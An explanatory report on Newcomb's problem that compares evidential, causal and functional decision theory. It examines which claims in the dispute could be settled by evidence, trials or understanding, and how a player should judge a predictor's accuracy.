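# Evidence and Understanding in Decision Theory: When Simulations and Thought Experiments Can Settle a Dispute

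## Newcomb's problem and the theories it divides

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. When people disagree about a choice, they usually hold different beliefs about the facts or want different things. Newcomb's problem is the best-known exception. Two people can accept every stated fact about it, both want as much money as possible, and still disagree about what to do.

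William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton. The philosophical debate began with Nozick's 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice."

### The set-up

You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody will touch the contents again, and you know all of this.

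You also know that the predictor has an excellent record. Nozick gave no figure and wrote only of "enormous confidence". Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set the accuracy at 90 percent so that they could do calculations, and other writers use 95 or 99. Tossing a coin does not help, because Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees a random choice.

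Nozick observed in 1969 that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. He later went through readers' letters on the problem for Gardner's *Scientific American* column, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that no such predictor could exist. People who write to a mathematics column are not a random sample, so the margin between the camps means little, but the letters are decent evidence that the disagreement persists after a careful reading of the problem.

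### Two ways to draw the table

The case for two-boxing is easiest to see with the payoffs laid out by what the predictor forecast.

| | Forecast one-boxing (box full) | Forecast two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either column, and your choice can't change which column you are in because the forecast has already been made. Decision theorists say that one act *dominates* another when it does better in every possible state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing here. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the argument in another form, in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay you more. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. Since you already know what she would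 advise, you may as well do it even if you have no such friend.

One-boxers argue from the predictor's record that it has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly get $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1,000,000 if you take only one. Schmidtz and Wright illustrate this by redrawing the payoff table with the columns "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither act dominates any more. If the predictor is 90 percent likely to be correct, one-boxing looks far better.

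Both tables describe the same case correctly, so the dispute is over which should guide the choice. Dominance reasoning sometimes goes wrong. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student deciding whether to study for an exam draws up columns for "will pass" and "won't pass". In either column, she has more fun if she does not study, so she concludes that she should not study. She is mistaken because studying raises her chance of passing, so the columns are not independent of her choice. If her chance of passing is 90 percent if she studies and 20 percent if she does not, then on the chapter's values for fun and failure, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

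The columns therefore have to be independent of the act, either causally or probabilistically. In the student's case the two senses coincide, so there is no need to choose between them. In Newcomb's problem they differ. The contents of the opaque box are *causally* independent of your choice, since you cannot now affect them, but they are not *probabilistically* independent of it, since learning that you will one-box should make you more confident that the box is full. The two standard decision theories correspond to these two senses of independence.

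### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that you perform it. Philosophers often describe this as choosing the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose effects you expect to be best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect.

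Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a common form. They separate the factors your act can influence from those it cannot, and call the latter K. In Newcomb's problem K is simply whether the opaque box is full, and the act and K together fix what you get, so their formulas reduce to these:

EDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(A, K)

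CDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K) × u(A, K)

Here u(A, K) is the utility of doing A when K holds, and Σ sums over the possible versions of K. The two formulas differ only in the probability. A follower of EDT uses Pr(K | A), the probability of K given that she does A, while a follower of CDT uses Pr(K), her unconditional probability for K.

Take the predictor to be right 90 percent of the time, and treat dollars as utility. On EDT the sums are:

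- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. For CDT, let q be your probability that the opaque box is full, which is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. If you think the box is as likely full as empty, for example, these come to $500,000 and $501,000. The predictor's accuracy may alter q, but two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

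How accurate does the predictor have to be before EDT favours one box? Write p for the accuracy and suppose that it is the same for people who one-box and people who two-box. One-boxing is better when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. Moving the p terms to the left gives 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is this low because the visible prize is so small compared with the hidden one. In general, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so with $500,000 in the transparent box it would rise to 0.75.

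Many of the letter-writers did this calculation and saw no problem. Nozick pointed out that the figure of 0.5005 assumes utility proportional to money. One correspondent, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree only because they value money differently. Nozick answered that a one-boxer and a two-boxer may make the same choices among ordinary gambles, and those choices are how we measure the value people put on money. His answer seems right. Under CDT, moreover, two-boxing is the better choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, however steeply the value of each extra dollar falls.

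### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present a third, much newer theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. They start from the idea that a decision is the output of a procedure, and that the same procedure can run in more than one place. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

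Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If 6288 + 1048 is entered into each, both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, yet it would be odd to imagine one working calculator giving a different sum while the other still gave 7336. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that two systems that compute the same function both depend on its output. On their account, a predictor with an accurate model of you is like the second calculator. When a follower of FDT considers one-boxing, she therefore imagines a world in which the predictor also predicted one-boxing. If such a predictor is 90% accurate, she calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box.

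A follower of FDT makes the same choice as a follower of EDT, but for a different reason. The follower of EDT treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor did. The follower of FDT treats the choice and the prediction as two results of one computation, and she ignores any other kind of evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that the formula for FDT has the same form as the one for CDT. In FDT, however, K contains only the factors that your decision procedure cannot influence. The prediction belongs in K under CDT because it is made before you reach for a box, but not under FDT, because it depends on your decision procedure.

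This definition is less exact than the other two. Logic determines what a procedure outputs for a given input, so imagining a different output means imagining a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) do give an expression for FDT, as the expected utility of intervening on a decision rule in a graph whose arrows can represent logical consequence as well as physical causation. They add that no one can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the effects of such an intervention from observation or experiment.

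### Three further cases

On Newcomb's problem alone EDT and FDT agree. Other cases separate them, and philosophers argue from these nearly as often as from the original.

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
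| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, you can see into both boxes. The predictor put the million in the second box if it forecast that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, and otherwise left that box empty. Suppose you see that both are full. A follower of CDT takes both for the usual reason. A follower of EDT also takes both, because she can already see the million and her choice gives her no further evidence about what the box holds. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000, because she evaluates how the rule "one-box on seeing a full box" bears on the whole situation, including the predictor's earlier decision whether to fill the box.

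MacDermott and colleagues call reasoning "updateless" when, as here, the observation does not narrow the calculation. They show that updatelessness alone accounts for the one-boxing in this case, since a version of CDT that chose among rules in the same way would also take one box. The italicised condition is also needed. If the predictor had simply forecast "one box" or "two boxes", a player could adopt the rule of one-boxing only when the million is missing. Every forecast about that player would then be wrong, so the predictor could not be called reliable.

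**The prisoner's dilemma against a copy.** You and a copy of you, in separate rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect. The copy runs the same decision procedure as you on relevantly the same input. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each of you gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. A follower of CDT defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does and your choice cannot causally affect the copy's. A follower of EDT cooperates, because your cooperation is strong evidence that the copy cooperates. A follower of FDT also cooperates, because on that theory both choices are the same output of one decision procedure.

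The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis (1979) made the correspondence clear by recasting the dilemma so that a prisoner who doesn't inform on the other puts a million dollars in the other's opaque box. Under EDT, you should cooperate even without a perfect copy, as long as your confidence that the other player will match your choice exceeds the same 0.5005 threshold, whatever that confidence is based on. Under FDT, a resemblance between you and the other player gives you a reason to cooperate only if it comes from a shared procedure.

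**The smoking lesion.** Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and causes cancer in 99 percent of those who have it, while people without the lesion get cancer 1 percent of the time. You enjoy smoking but care far more about not having cancer, and you do not know whether you have the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares give the case in this form and credit it to Brian Skyrms. Nozick had already described a similar case in his 1969 essay, in which a man would like to be a scholar but considers a career in baseball because a gene for a fatal disease also disposes its carriers to scholarship. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to reason this way.

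A follower of CDT smokes, because smoking is enjoyable and does no harm. A follower of FDT also smokes, because the lesion doesn't run or model anyone's decision procedure. On the usual reading, a follower of EDT refrains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which smoking is worth 1, cancer costs 10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. Under EDT, the expected value is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, even though smoking is better by 1 whether or not a person has cancer.

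Some defenders of EDT reject that verdict. They argue that if the lesion works by producing a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and choosing to smoke adds no more. The probability of cancer is then the same whether or not the agent smokes, so EDT favours smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT built on it also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The defence depends on how the lesion operates, which the standard description leaves partly open. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) therefore splits the case into two versions, one in which the lesion affects the desire to smoke and one in which it affects the decision rule itself. According to the paper, everyone agrees with CDT's answer to the first version, and the second would be more productive to debate than Newcomb's problem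 because it is simpler.

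## Sorting the claims in a dispute by the support they can have

An argument for any of these theories mixes several kinds of claims. An observer could check some against a record of past games. Others follow from the description of the case. At least one is about how people ought to choose, and no record of past games could establish that claim by itself.

### Evidence and understanding

In this report, a claim is *evidence-based* if observed cases similar in relevant ways to the one in question support it. A claim is *understanding-based* if its support comes from grasping how a mechanism works or what a description implies, without such observed cases.

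Suppose doctors gave a drug to thousands of patients and a placebo to thousands of similar patients, and far more of those who took the drug recovered. The doctors know that the drug works even if nobody can explain how. An engineer with a new bridge design is in the opposite position. No bridge has been built to her design, but she can calculate the load on each beam and conclude that the bridge will hold. Her conclusion still depends on observation, because somebody had to measure the strength of the steel.

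Philosophers of medicine draw a similar line between difference-making evidence, which shows that a treatment changes outcomes, and mechanistic evidence, which shows how. According to *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19*, the main advantage of randomisation is that a trial can be a "black-box tool" that supports a causal conclusion even when we don't know how the treatment works. Understanding-based claims are a broader class than mechanistic ones, since some can be supported by the wording of a case alone. For example, a reader can work out whether White mates in two in a chess problem without playing the game.

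Evidence fails when the observed cases do not represent the new one. A trial on young adults may mislead a doctor whose patient is 85. It can also be hard to tell which cases count as similar. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) gives this difficulty as one reason estimates of what would have happened under another decision are so contentious.

Understanding fails when the model is wrong or leaves something out, as when an engineer forgets the wind. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* describes how researchers expected oestrogens to lower blood lipid levels and so predicted, wrongly, that they would reduce deaths from heart disease. Partly because of failures like this, evidence-based medicine ranks comparative trials above reasoning from mechanisms, as *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* explains. Decision theorists can't simply adopt that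 ranking, because they often have no trials.

### Five claims in one sentence

Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on an online reference site, gives the original argument for one-boxing in three short steps: people who take only the opaque box tend to walk away rich, people who take both tend to walk away poor, and it is better to be rich than poor. In conversation this becomes "you should one-box, because one-boxers get rich." Five separate claims are at stake in that sentence:

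1. The predictor has been right so far.
2. The predictor will be right about you.
3. One-boxers therefore average more than two-boxers.
4. If you take one box, you would have had $1,000 more by taking both.
5. You ought to maximise one particular quantity, such as the average winnings of people who choose as you do, and not another, such as the amount your own act adds.

The list includes the two-boxer's reply about the missed $1,000 because "get rich" is ambiguous. *Newcomb University*, a dialogue, quotes Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, as writing that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn. This might mean that people who one-box end up rich, which nearly everyone grants, or that taking one box makes a person richer than taking both would have, which followers of CDT deny.

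### The record and the forecast

The claim that the predictor has been right so far is evidence-based. A log of forecasts, recorded before the choices and checked against them afterwards, would support it. An error or a batch of missing entries in the log would count against it. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never been wrong as far as you know, and its successes include your own earlier choices and those of people like you in this situation. One-boxers and two-boxers both accept this record as part of the case.

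Whether the predictor will be right about *you* is a separate question, which either evidence or understanding could help to answer. The evidence would be that earlier players resembled you in whatever the predictor relies on. Understanding would require knowing how the predictor works. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines a predictor that scans each player's brain for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Someone who knew why that property leads to one-boxing might trust the scan without a long record of correct predictions.

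A relevant difference between you and the earlier players would count against the forecast. If they all chose on impulse, their games may be a poor guide to somebody who has spent years reading decision theory. The two camps agree here too. A follower of CDT who takes both boxes fully expects that the predictor was right and that she will go home with $1,000.

### Why one-boxers average more

If 500 players take one box and 500 take both, and a predictor correctly predicts the choices of 90 percent of each group, it fills the box for 450 of the one-boxers and 50 of the two-boxers. The one-boxers then average $900,000 and the two-boxers $101,000, as a follower of EDT expects. The $799,000 gap is an *observed comparison*, meaning the difference in average outcome between those who chose one act and those who chose the other, with nothing held fixed.

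We don't need to run a trial to establish that one-boxers end up richer on average. The payoffs, the rule for filling the box and the predictor's accuracy determine the averages, apart from chance variation in a small sample. Once we accept the description of the game, only an error in reasoning could count against the claim. If an experimenter staged the game and one-boxers did not come out ahead over many rounds, we would conclude that the game did not match its description. Wells notes in a footnote that anyone justified in believing the description is justified in believing that one-boxers are richer on average. He has no motive to concede this lightly, because he thinks the argument from their riches is unsound.

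Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that Nozick's "enormous confidence" describes only the player's state of mind, so it doesn't establish how accurate the predictor is. A player could have that confidence in a predictor that had merely been lucky and now filled the box by tossing a coin. One-boxers would then average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000.

Greene argues that theorists who speak of one-boxers' riches must also be assuming that the player's beliefs are accurate. On his account, they describe everything in the player's outlook that bears on the decision, imagine a situation in which her probabilities match the objective chances, and then deduce the average results for each choice or each kind of chooser. In such a situation, calling the predictor reliable means that one-boxing has a high chance of following a forecast of one-boxing, and likewise for two-boxing.

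More exactly, the relevant chances are that of a one-boxing forecast among people who one-box and that of a two-boxing forecast among people who two-box.

The assumption is fair in a debate about rationality. As Greene remarks, nobody rejects a flu treatment because it fails to cure patients who wrongly believe they have flu. But under this assumption, the claim about averages is only that one-boxers average more *if* the confidence is correct. The 90 percent record that Schmidtz and Wright stipulate partly avoids this problem, because a record is a fact about the predictor. It still covers only past players, so the averages for future players depend on the forecast as well as the record.

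The parties agree once the condition is in place. In *Why one-box?*, an imaginary dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong, the speaker who defends two-boxing readily grants that one-boxing agents end up better off. He disputes only how much of their winnings to credit to the decision.

### The $1,000 left behind

The two-boxer replies that every one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes, which is the dominance argument again. This is an *act comparison*, a claim about what changes if the act changes while the prediction already made stays fixed. Its support is understanding-based because it follows from the payoffs and the stipulation that your choice cannot alter the contents of the opaque box. Evidence that the choice does alter them would count against it.

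No one could observe the missing $1,000. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the general difficulty its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of a treatment t on a person u, compared with an alternative c, is Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u), where Y<sub>t</sub>(u) is the outcome the person would have under t and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) is the outcome the same person would have under c. We can observe either term but never both. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course, we will never see the score she would have had that year on the old one.

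Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that something stays the same. If I flick a switch and the light comes on, I conclude that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because I assume the light was not about to come on by itself. A one-boxer can reason the same way. After the game, she can look at the $1,000 she left behind and at what her own box contained. She only has to assume that her box would have contained the same if she had taken both. This is a very safe assumption for a sealed box that nobody touched, but she cannot test it by playing a single game.

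The other way is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on one individual. The average effect is the average of Y<sub>t</sub> minus the average of Y<sub>c</sub>, and we can measure the two averages on different people. Suppose the predictor forecasts what each of our 1,000 players would choose and fills the boxes accordingly. An experimenter then tosses a coin for each player to decide how many boxes that player takes. Half of the opaque boxes are full, 450 from correct forecasts of one-boxing and 50 from mistaken ones. The coin spreads these full boxes evenly between the players who take one box and those who take two.

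| | Average with one box | Average with both boxes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players choose for themselves | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 in favour of one box |
| A coin decides | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 in favour of both |

These are expected figures, and a real trial would be noisy. With 500 players in each group, luck would typically shift the difference by about $32,000 in either direction. The trial could still show that assigning people one box does not bring them an extra $799,000, but it would be far too noisy to detect a difference of $1,000. To cut the typical error to $500, the experimenter would need two million players in each group. In practice, the trial would test whether the act affects the contents of the opaque box, and the experimenter would establish the $1,000 by counting the money in the other box.

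The trial also depends on the coin being independent of the forecast. Under Nozick's rule, the box stays empty if the predictor foresees a random choice, so a predictor that knew about the trial would leave every box empty. The averages would be $0 and $1,000, and the difference would still be $1,000. Arbital suggests dropping that rule and assuming that the predictor can foresee coin tosses. The contents would then match the assignments, and the trial would show a large advantage for taking one box. A follower of CDT could reply that the randomisation had failed, because the boxes given to the two groups already differed before anyone touched them. So even a randomised trial can support a causal conclusion only if we understand something about the set-up.

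The coin forces some players to act against their inclination, whereas the two-boxer's reply is about people who chose one box freely. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, note that when there are only two options, some simple algebra bridges the gap. The $501,000 average for players assigned both boxes is a mixture. Half of them would have taken both anyway, and from the free games we know that such people average $101,000. The rest would have taken one box, so their average must be

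(501,000 − 0.5 × 101,000) ÷ 0.5 = $901,000.

People of this kind average $900,000 when they choose for themselves. An experiment can therefore support the claim that one-boxers, as a group, would have had $1,000 more.

The trial cannot show that each player's act makes no difference to the contents of their box. It finds half of the boxes full in both groups, which we would expect if no player's act made a difference. But we would see the same figures if half of the players had boxes that were full only when they took one box, and the other half had boxes that were full only when they took both. Shpitser and Pearl report that experiments cannot in general determine how the two outcomes go together in the same individual without further assumptions. According to *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), the probability that a treatment harms rather than helps cannot be determined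 for the same reason. We dismiss the second possibility because we understand that a player's choice does not change what is in a sealed box.

In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) remarks that decision theories may seem untestable because counterfactuals are untestable, before turning to agents that learn from their rewards. This is true of counterfactuals about a single player, but those about averages can sometimes be tested.

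Followers of CDT accept the act comparison, and followers of EDT can accept it too while denying that it should guide the choice. Followers of FDT object that it leaves out the link between your decision procedure and the prediction. They argue that if you had decided to take both boxes, the predictor would probably have forecast it, and you would have had $1,000. They are making a *rule comparison*, which concerns what changes if the agent's decision rule changes before the prediction. A follower of FDT can still accept every figure in the table, because the coin determines the choice in the trial, rather than her decision procedure.

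### Which quantity to maximise

All three theories are therefore consistent with both rows of the table. Even a follower of EDT would hope that the coin assigns her both boxes, since the toss is not evidence about the contents and she would gain $1,000. A result that the parties already expect could not persuade any of them to adopt another's standard.

A surprising result could change what they do. Suppose the players assigned one box did far better, and nobody could find a fault in the randomisation. A follower of CDT might conclude that the act somehow affects the contents. She would then start taking one box, still choosing the act with the best expected effects. Someone who one-boxes only because he believes his choice fills the box would have a reason to stop if the trial came out as expected. In both cases the trial changes a belief about the boxes but not the person's standard of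 choice.

Wells sets out one version of the argument for one-boxing: one-boxing maximises expected return, an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return, so one-boxing is rational. The step from the facts to the standard is easy to miss because "expected return" sounds neutral. Here it means the average return given that you choose the option, which is what EDT tells you to maximise, so the argument assumes the point that followers of CDT reject. An appeal to good sense has the same problem. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Stern calls it a truism that we should choose whatever we expect to leave us better off, and he thinks that defenders of CDT need to explain how their advice fits it. They can answer that two-boxing leaves you $1,000 better off than you would otherwise have been.

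Support for a standard has to come from elsewhere, such as more general principles or its implications in other cases. A one-boxer who relied on the observed comparison might give it up if she found that it implies she shouldn't smoke in the lesion case, where smoking is harmless. Greene would have the parties argue instead about whether to vary acts or whole decision theories.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that the dispute between EDT and CDT "does not turn on any difference in normative principles" (quoted in Stern, *Decision and Intervention*). Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, explains their idea with a medical example. Suppose that people who take a certain substance are less likely to have some disease, but only because health-conscious people both take it and exercise. If you hear that somebody takes the substance, you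 should think her less likely to have the disease, but not if you hear that an experimenter gave it to her at random. The random assignment is an *intervention*, a cause of the act that is independent of the act's usual causes. On Glymour and Meek's view, everyone should use EDT's formula, and followers of CDT reach a different answer because they regard their own decisions as interventions.

If they are right, what to maximise depends on how decisions are caused, and in particular on whether choosing a box is more like having a coin choose for you or more like the free choices that the predictor foresees. The trial could not settle this, since it shows only what happens when a coin chooses. Schwarz doubts that a player in Newcomb's problem could regard her decision as an intervention, because she should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides.

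He also argues that the proposal misdescribes CDT. Earlier causes may fully determine a robot's choice, leaving no room for an intervention, yet the robot still has a decision to make. A random muscle twitch could also count as an intervention without being anyone's choice.

Schwarz raises a further objection, taken from Stern, that interventions can themselves be misleading evidence. Suppose you are evenly divided between two hypotheses. On one, an intervention and a good outcome each have a probability of 0.9, and on the other each has a probability of 0.1. Both hypotheses treat the two events as independent. But learning that the intervention occurred raises your confidence in the favourable hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, so your probability for the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. You are certain that intervening does nothing to bring about the good outcome. Under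 Glymour and Meek's proposal you would still intervene to receive the good news, but a follower of CDT would not.

Schwarz concludes that the repair is to consider each causal hypothesis separately, as Lewis did. In Newcomb's problem, that means considering the case where the box is full and the case where it is empty, and two-boxing comes out ahead whether or not the decision is an intervention. The parties can therefore agree about the causes of the decision and still disagree about what to hold fixed.

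## Checking the evidence that a predictor is accurate

Newcomb's problem stipulates the predictor's record, but a person facing real boxes would have to work out what the record is evidence of. A predictor that has been "right 95 percent of the time" could be remarkable, useless or cheating, and what EDT and CDT recommend depends on which it is.

### Accuracy by choice

The player needs to know the predictor's *accuracy by choice*, meaning how often it is right about people who one-box (r<sub>1</sub>) and, separately, how often it is right about people who two-box (r<sub>2</sub>). A single percentage is not enough because a real predictor might be much better with one kind of player than with the other. The threshold of 0.5005 was calculated on the assumption that r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> were equal.

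Under EDT, one-boxing is worth r<sub>1</sub> × $1,000,000, because a one-boxer finds the money whenever the predictor was right about her. A two-boxer finds it only when the predictor was wrong about her, which has a probability of 1 − r<sub>2</sub>, and she gets the visible $1,000 as well. One-boxing is therefore better when

r<sub>1</sub> × 1,000,000 > (1 − r<sub>2</sub>) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Dividing by a million and moving r<sub>2</sub> to the left gives

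r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> > 1.001.

If the two accuracies are equal, each has to exceed 0.5005, as before. With other prizes, the sum of the two accuracies has to exceed one plus the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

One-boxers find the box full with frequency r<sub>1</sub> and two-boxers with frequency 1 − r<sub>2</sub>, so the gap between them is r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> − 1. EDT favours one box when that gap is more than 0.1 percentage points, since a 0.1 percent chance of a million dollars is worth the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up. Doctors judge a diagnostic test in a similar way, by how often it is positive among the sick and negative among the healthy. They need both rates because a test that always comes back positive detects every case of the disease but is useless for diagnosis.

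Suppose that 95 of every 100 people take one box, and that the predictor guesses "one box" every time without looking at anybody. It is right 95 percent of the time. But it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its accuracies for the two groups sum to 1. All the opaque boxes are full, so one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. A follower of EDT takes both boxes because her choice is no evidence about the contents. A follower of CDT always takes both, so the two theories lead to the same choice here.

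The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out this gap in 1975. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, explains that Levi took "highly accurate" to mean the overall success rate. Because the two accuracies that EDT needs can't be worked out from that rate, Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal answers that we should state the accuracy for each choice, because the puzzle is about a skilled predictor. This fills the gap in the thought experiment, but a player who has heard only an overall percentage still can't apply EDT.

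The same confusion can arise in the other direction. Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker recalling that when he first heard the problem, he assumed almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90 percent of the time by always guessing "both". Such a predictor would leave every opaque box empty. Stalnaker adds that he was wrong about what people choose.

| Predictor | Right overall | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Sum | EDT advises |
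|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "one box"; 95 of 100 people one-box | 95% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | both boxes |
| Always guesses "both"; 90 of 100 people two-box | 90% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | both boxes |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | both boxes |
| Has modest skill with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.20 | one box |

The predictor in the last row has a much worse overall record than those in the first two, but it is the only one for which EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

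A perfect record is good evidence that a predictor is accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers only if it includes enough of each. If 95 of the 100 people in the log took one box, only five games test the predictor's accuracy on two-boxers. A predictor with a 50% chance of being right about each two-boxer would get all five right one time in 32.

### Whether the record applies to you

Even a large record with both accuracies describes other people. EDT asks for probabilities given everything the agent knows, and she knows a great deal about herself that she doesn't know about the players in the log. Neal therefore makes it a condition of a genuine Newcomb problem that nothing you know about yourself changes the predictor's accuracy. If C means that the prediction is correct, B stands for everything you know, and R is the predictor's accuracy, which he usually takes to be the same for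 both choices, the condition is

Pr(C | you one-box, B) = Pr(C | you two-box, B) = R.

B includes private facts, such as having hated your course in decision theory, and facts about your own deliberation, such as having first leaned towards one box. Neal allows a small margin of error, since no real player could satisfy the equation exactly.

He illustrates the condition with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), who favour one-boxing and meant it to embarrass two-boxers. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time, plays the game with two contestants. The first, a single parent, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, and she says Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. She takes both boxes while her classmates nod, finds the opaque box empty, and leaves with $1,000, muttering that she would have got nothing if she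 had taken only that box.

Neal points out that the student is right. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes and that Cassandra had no other evidence, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Leaving the $1,000 behind would not make it more likely that the box was full. In effect, both boxes are transparent to her, so EDT and CDT both advise her to take the $1,000.

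Calculating accuracy separately for each choice gives the same answer, provided the player uses the accuracies for people who share whatever she knows about herself. Over all contestants, Cassandra's accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers sum to about 1.98. Among philosophy students, the sum is 1, because Cassandra always forecasts two-boxing and so is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer. In reality, knowing that someone is a philosopher would be a poor basis for a forecast. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers (2020) in which about 31 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40 percent two-boxing.

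Neal tries to mend the story by supposing that the student has just come from a career in military intelligence and does not know what philosophers think about the problem. If she regards herself as a typical student, her choice is now evidence of what such students do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, the condition fails again, because Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students without any insight into former intelligence officers.

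This kind of exemption is harder to claim when the predictor is very accurate. You might well be among the 10 percent of people that a predictor with 90 percent accuracy gets wrong, but it is much less plausible that you are among the 0.01 percent that one with 99.99 percent accuracy gets wrong.

A predictor's accuracy can also depend on the stakes. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a post on LessWrong, asks the reader to imagine one cent in the transparent box and then gradually raise the amount to $100 million. Almost everyone takes one box at first and switches to taking both at some amount. Near that amount, a person has only a slight preference, and small accidents might decide what she does. A predictor whose record comes from players far from their switching points may do no better than chance with someone close to hers.

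### Prediction or trickery

In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a superintelligence called Omega has been correct on all 100 observed occasions. A player who sees such a record should consider whether a stage trick produced it. If the opaque box had a false bottom, and an accomplice removed the million whenever someone reached for both boxes, the record would look the same.

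Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. A perfect predictor and a competent cheat would both almost certainly succeed 100 times in a row, so that record does not change the odds between them. It does count against an honest but less accurate predictor, since one that is right 90 percent of the time would produce such a run only about once in 38,000 attempts. A flawless record should therefore make a player take trickery more seriously, especially since she has probably seen conjurors before but never a flawless predictor.

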